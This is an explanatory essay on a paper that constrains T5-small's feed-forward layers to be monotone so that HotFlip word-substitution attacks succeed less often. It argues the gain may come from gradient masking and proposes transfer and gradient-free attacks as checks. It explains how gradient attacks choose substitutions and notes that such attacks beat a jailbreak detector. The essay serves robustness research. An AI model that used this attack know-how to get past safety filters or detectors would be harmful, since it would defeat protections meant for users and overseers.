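A malware detector can be monotone in its input because its features have a natural direction, such as from fewer library calls to more. The words of a text have no such order, so Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, made only some of a language model's internal layers monotone. A word-substitution attack then succeeded much less often. But the attack relied on gradients, and the constraint may have made those gradients less useful without removing the errors.

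### An order inside the hidden state

The model was T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters and turns one text into another. Like other transformers, it splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers then transform each token's hidden state separately. Cooper and colleagues constrained only the feed-forward layers.

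Let h be a hidden state. A fixed matrix A computes s = Ah, a list that records how far h extends in each of several fixed directions. One hidden state counts as at least as high as another if no entry of its s is lower. The layer computes

F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah),

where g is a small network with non-decreasing activations and weights that softplus keeps non-negative. A⁺ turns the output of g back into a hidden state, and it satisfies AA⁺ = I, so applying A to the result recovers that output unchanged. The layer therefore replaces s with s + g(s). Neither term falls when s rises, so the layer preserves the order.

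Entries of h can still fall when s rises. Suppose h has two entries, s = h₁ − h₂, A⁺ = (½, −½) and g is ReLU. The layer maps the hidden state (3, 1) to (4, 0) and (4, 1) to (5.5, −0.5). Raising the first input entry from 3 to 4 therefore lowers the second output entry from 0 to −0.5, although s after the layer rises from 4 to 6. Cooper and colleagues call the entries of s semantic coordinates, but the constraint does not make any direction correspond to a meaning such as "more evidence".

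Attention does not preserve order between one feed-forward layer and the next. It averages values from different tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens. If two tokens have values 1 and 3 and equal weights, the average is 2. If the first value then rises to 1.2 and its weight to 0.8, the average falls to 1.56. Cooper and colleagues left attention unconstrained so that the model could represent negation and contradiction.

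The whole model is therefore not monotone in its input and has no counterpart to the malware detectors' add-only guarantee. The proof that excludes pockets does not apply either. The task is summarization, which has no threshold and no true class boundary that could enclose an error.

### Summary quality and attack results

Cooper and colleagues fine-tuned the monotone model on about 150,000 summarization examples and compared it with an ordinary T5-small fine-tuned on the same data. Softplus cannot reproduce the pretrained model's negative weights, so the monotone model started with a much higher loss, 4.97 compared with 2.94. By the end of training, its loss was 2.54 and the ordinary model's was 2.21, so the monotone model gave the correct next token a probability about 28% lower, on (geometric) average.

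The summaries differed less. ROUGE-L scores a summary from 0 to 100 by the longest sequence of words it shares, in the same order, with a human-written summary. The table gives averages over 200 articles from each of two news datasets, and results for an attack on 100 articles from the first dataset.

| Model | ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L, XSUM | Attack success | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
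| Original T5-small | 26.6 | 13.3 | 69% | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 25.0 | 13.3 | 63% | 0.35 |
| Monotone model | 24.2 | 12.9 | 19% | 0.14 |

The paper's abstract compares the monotone model's 19% attack success rate with the original model's 69%. The fine-tuned baseline is a fairer comparison because it had the same training data as the monotone model. The monotone model's ROUGE-L score on CNN/DailyMail was 2.4 points lower than the original model's and 0.8 points lower than the baseline's. In both comparisons, the drop in attack success is too large to be chance variation among 100 articles.

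The attack was HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) designed to avoid testing every possible substitution. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to estimate how much each replacement would raise the loss. One backward pass through the network yields estimates for all replacements. Cooper and colleagues picked the five positions with the largest gradients and inserted the token with the highest estimate at each.

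The paper defines a successful attack in one place as a 10% drop in ROUGE-L and in another as a 10% rise in loss. The reported numbers fit the second definition, since dividing each model's average rise by its average percentage rise gives starting losses of about 2.0, 2.2 and 2.7, close to what one would expect from training. The monotone model had the highest starting loss, so its loss had to rise by about 0.27 for an attack to count, compared with 0.22 for the baseline. This makes the success rates slightly too favourable to the monotone model, but it cannot explain most of the difference, because the monotone model's average rise was also 60% smaller.

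A rise in loss also doesn't always mean that the model has made an error. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that replacing whole words often changes the meaning of a text, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. When they allowed only replacements likely to preserve the meaning, one or two swaps could fool a sentiment classifier on 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Cooper and colleagues describe no such restriction. If their attack changes "acquitted" to "convicted" in a court report, a good summary should change too. Its loss measured against the old summary will then rise, so a model that ignored the new word would look more robust.

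A second attack searched for a short sequence of tokens that would raise the loss when placed before any article. It had almost no effect on any model. The loss rose by 0.73% for the monotone model, 0.89% for the baseline and 0.97% for the original. Cooper and colleagues consider these differences too small to support strong conclusions.

They also repeated HotFlip with two other random seeds and got identical results, which they take as a sign of stability. But the attack as they describe it always picks the largest gradients and the highest estimates, with no random choices, so the same model and articles should give the same result every time. Comparing training runs would be more informative. The appendix describes five training seeds, but the results tables use only one.

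The paper's discussion also claims reduced vulnerability to "jailbreak-style attacks". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. The paper reports no separate test of this claim, and a small summarization model that was never trained to refuse requests would be poorly suited to one.

### Whether weaker gradients hide errors

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the constraint weakens the gradients that HotFlip uses. Their argument assumes an activation that levels off at large inputs, as the sigmoid does. A unit on the flat part is saturated and adds almost nothing to the gradient. Because g has non-negative weights, raising s can only push the unit further along the flat part. They offer this only as a plausible mechanism, and the paper includes no certificate of robustness.

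Non-negative weights alone do not weaken gradients. In s + g(s), each output entry has a slope of at least 1 in the corresponding input entry, because the slopes of g are non-negative. Sartor and colleagues measured exploding gradients in deep ReLU networks with non-negative weights. T5-small normally uses ReLU in its feed-forward layers. If the monotone version kept it, the saturation argument would not apply, because ReLU does not level off at large inputs.

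Even if gradients did become weaker, this could reduce the attack's success in two ways. The model may respond less to changed words, so that fewer harmful substitutions exist and the improvement is real. Or the model's output may be flat only near the original text, with large changes farther away that the gradient does not reveal. In that case the harmful substitutions still exist, but the attack fails to find them.

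Suppose, for example, that when the output of either of two sigmoid units falls, the loss rises by the same amount. The first unit has an input of 10 and is saturated, with an output of 0.99995 and a slope of about 0.000045. One replacement word would lower its input by 12, to −2, and its output to 0.12. HotFlip multiplies the change of 12 by the slope and estimates that the loss would rise by 0.0005, but it would actually rise by 0.88. The second unit has an input of 0, where the slope is 0.25, and another word would lower that input by 0.1. The estimated and actual rises are both 0.025. HotFlip therefore chooses the second word, although the first would raise the loss about 35 times as much.

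The persistence of saturation does not prevent this, because it holds only when s rises, and replacing a word can lower s. However, if every gradient shrank by the same factor, HotFlip would still choose the same words, because it only compares gradients with one another. Small gradients therefore impair its choice of words only if they shrink unevenly or become too small to compute accurately.

Gradient masking is a defence that works by making gradients useless to an attacker. The definition in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) includes gradients that are merely small. The closest precedent, *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), also involved saturation. It reported that image classifiers trained to keep their units saturated resisted gradient attacks. In *Comment on "Biologically inspired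 protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained a similar network and found that over 98% of the entries in its gradients were exactly zero. A simple gradient attack reduced its accuracy only from 97.2% to 96.6%. When they computed the gradients on a copy with less steep sigmoids and used the resulting images against the original network, its accuracy fell to 1.7%.

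The monotone T5-small is a less extreme case, since HotFlip still succeeded on 19 articles and the model's gradients cannot all have been zero. But the problem is common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists gradient masking among the most common reasons a defence looks effective but later fails.

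HotFlip misses far more successful attacks on some text classifiers than on others. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers of film reviews on examples generated by HotFlip, then compared the attack with an exhaustive search of all permitted substitutions. For a classifier that reads single characters, accuracy was 74.9% under HotFlip but only 25.8% under the exhaustive search. Even a short sentence can have thousands of variants with up to three typing errors. For a classifier that reads words, with replacements limited to synonyms, accuracy was 76.8% under HotFlip and 74.6% under the exhaustive search.

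Cooper and colleagues allowed a wide choice of replacements, so a gradient estimate can miss more of them. But they did not train their model against HotFlip, so it could not have adapted to that attack.

### Tests without the model's own gradients

The easiest test would reuse the articles that HotFlip altered to attack the baseline. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends such transfer attacks because they do not need the defended model's gradients. If those articles raised the monotone model's loss more than attacking it directly did, the direct attack would have missed harmful substitutions because the model's gradients did not reveal them. Kouzemtchenko's distilled malware detector failed a test of this kind. If the altered articles had little effect, that would be weaker evidence, this time for real robustness, because the two models may make different errors.

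A gradient-free attack would be more direct. It could try replacement tokens and keep whichever raises the loss most. T5-small has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so trying them all at each of five positions, one position at a time, takes about 160,000 evaluations per article. That is a lot for 100 articles but feasible with a model this small, and a random sample of tokens would take fewer evaluations. For images, Croce, Rauber and Hein (*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, 2019) found that an attack without gradient descent reduced the accuracy of ReLU networks to a similar or significantly lower level than established gradient attacks did.

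A stronger gradient attack would also help. Cooper and colleagues appear to compute the gradient once per article and replace all five tokens together. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a similar shortcut to generate training examples quickly, but tested their model with a search that recalculates the gradient after each change and keeps several candidates. That search still fooled the model 69% of the time, down from 98% without training on the shortcut's examples.

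None of these tests would show that monotonicity caused an improvement. The conversion to softplus also disrupted the pretrained weights and routed every feed-forward layer through A and A⁺. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends attacking a version that keeps such side changes but drops the defence. Here, that would be a T5-small with the same structure and equally disrupted weights, which could be positive or negative. If HotFlip also succeeded on only about a fifth of articles for that model, monotonicity would not be the reason for the low success rate.

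Even passing several tests for masked gradients would not rule out masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that passes the five usual tests, although masking is the main source of its apparent robustness.

Limited literature searches in October 2026 found no replication, released code or gradient-free attack for the monotone T5-small. Gradient-free attacks are practical for text models. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) ran word-substitution attacks with and without gradients on a jailbreak detector with a different structural constraint, and both kinds mostly succeeded on direct requests for harmful content.
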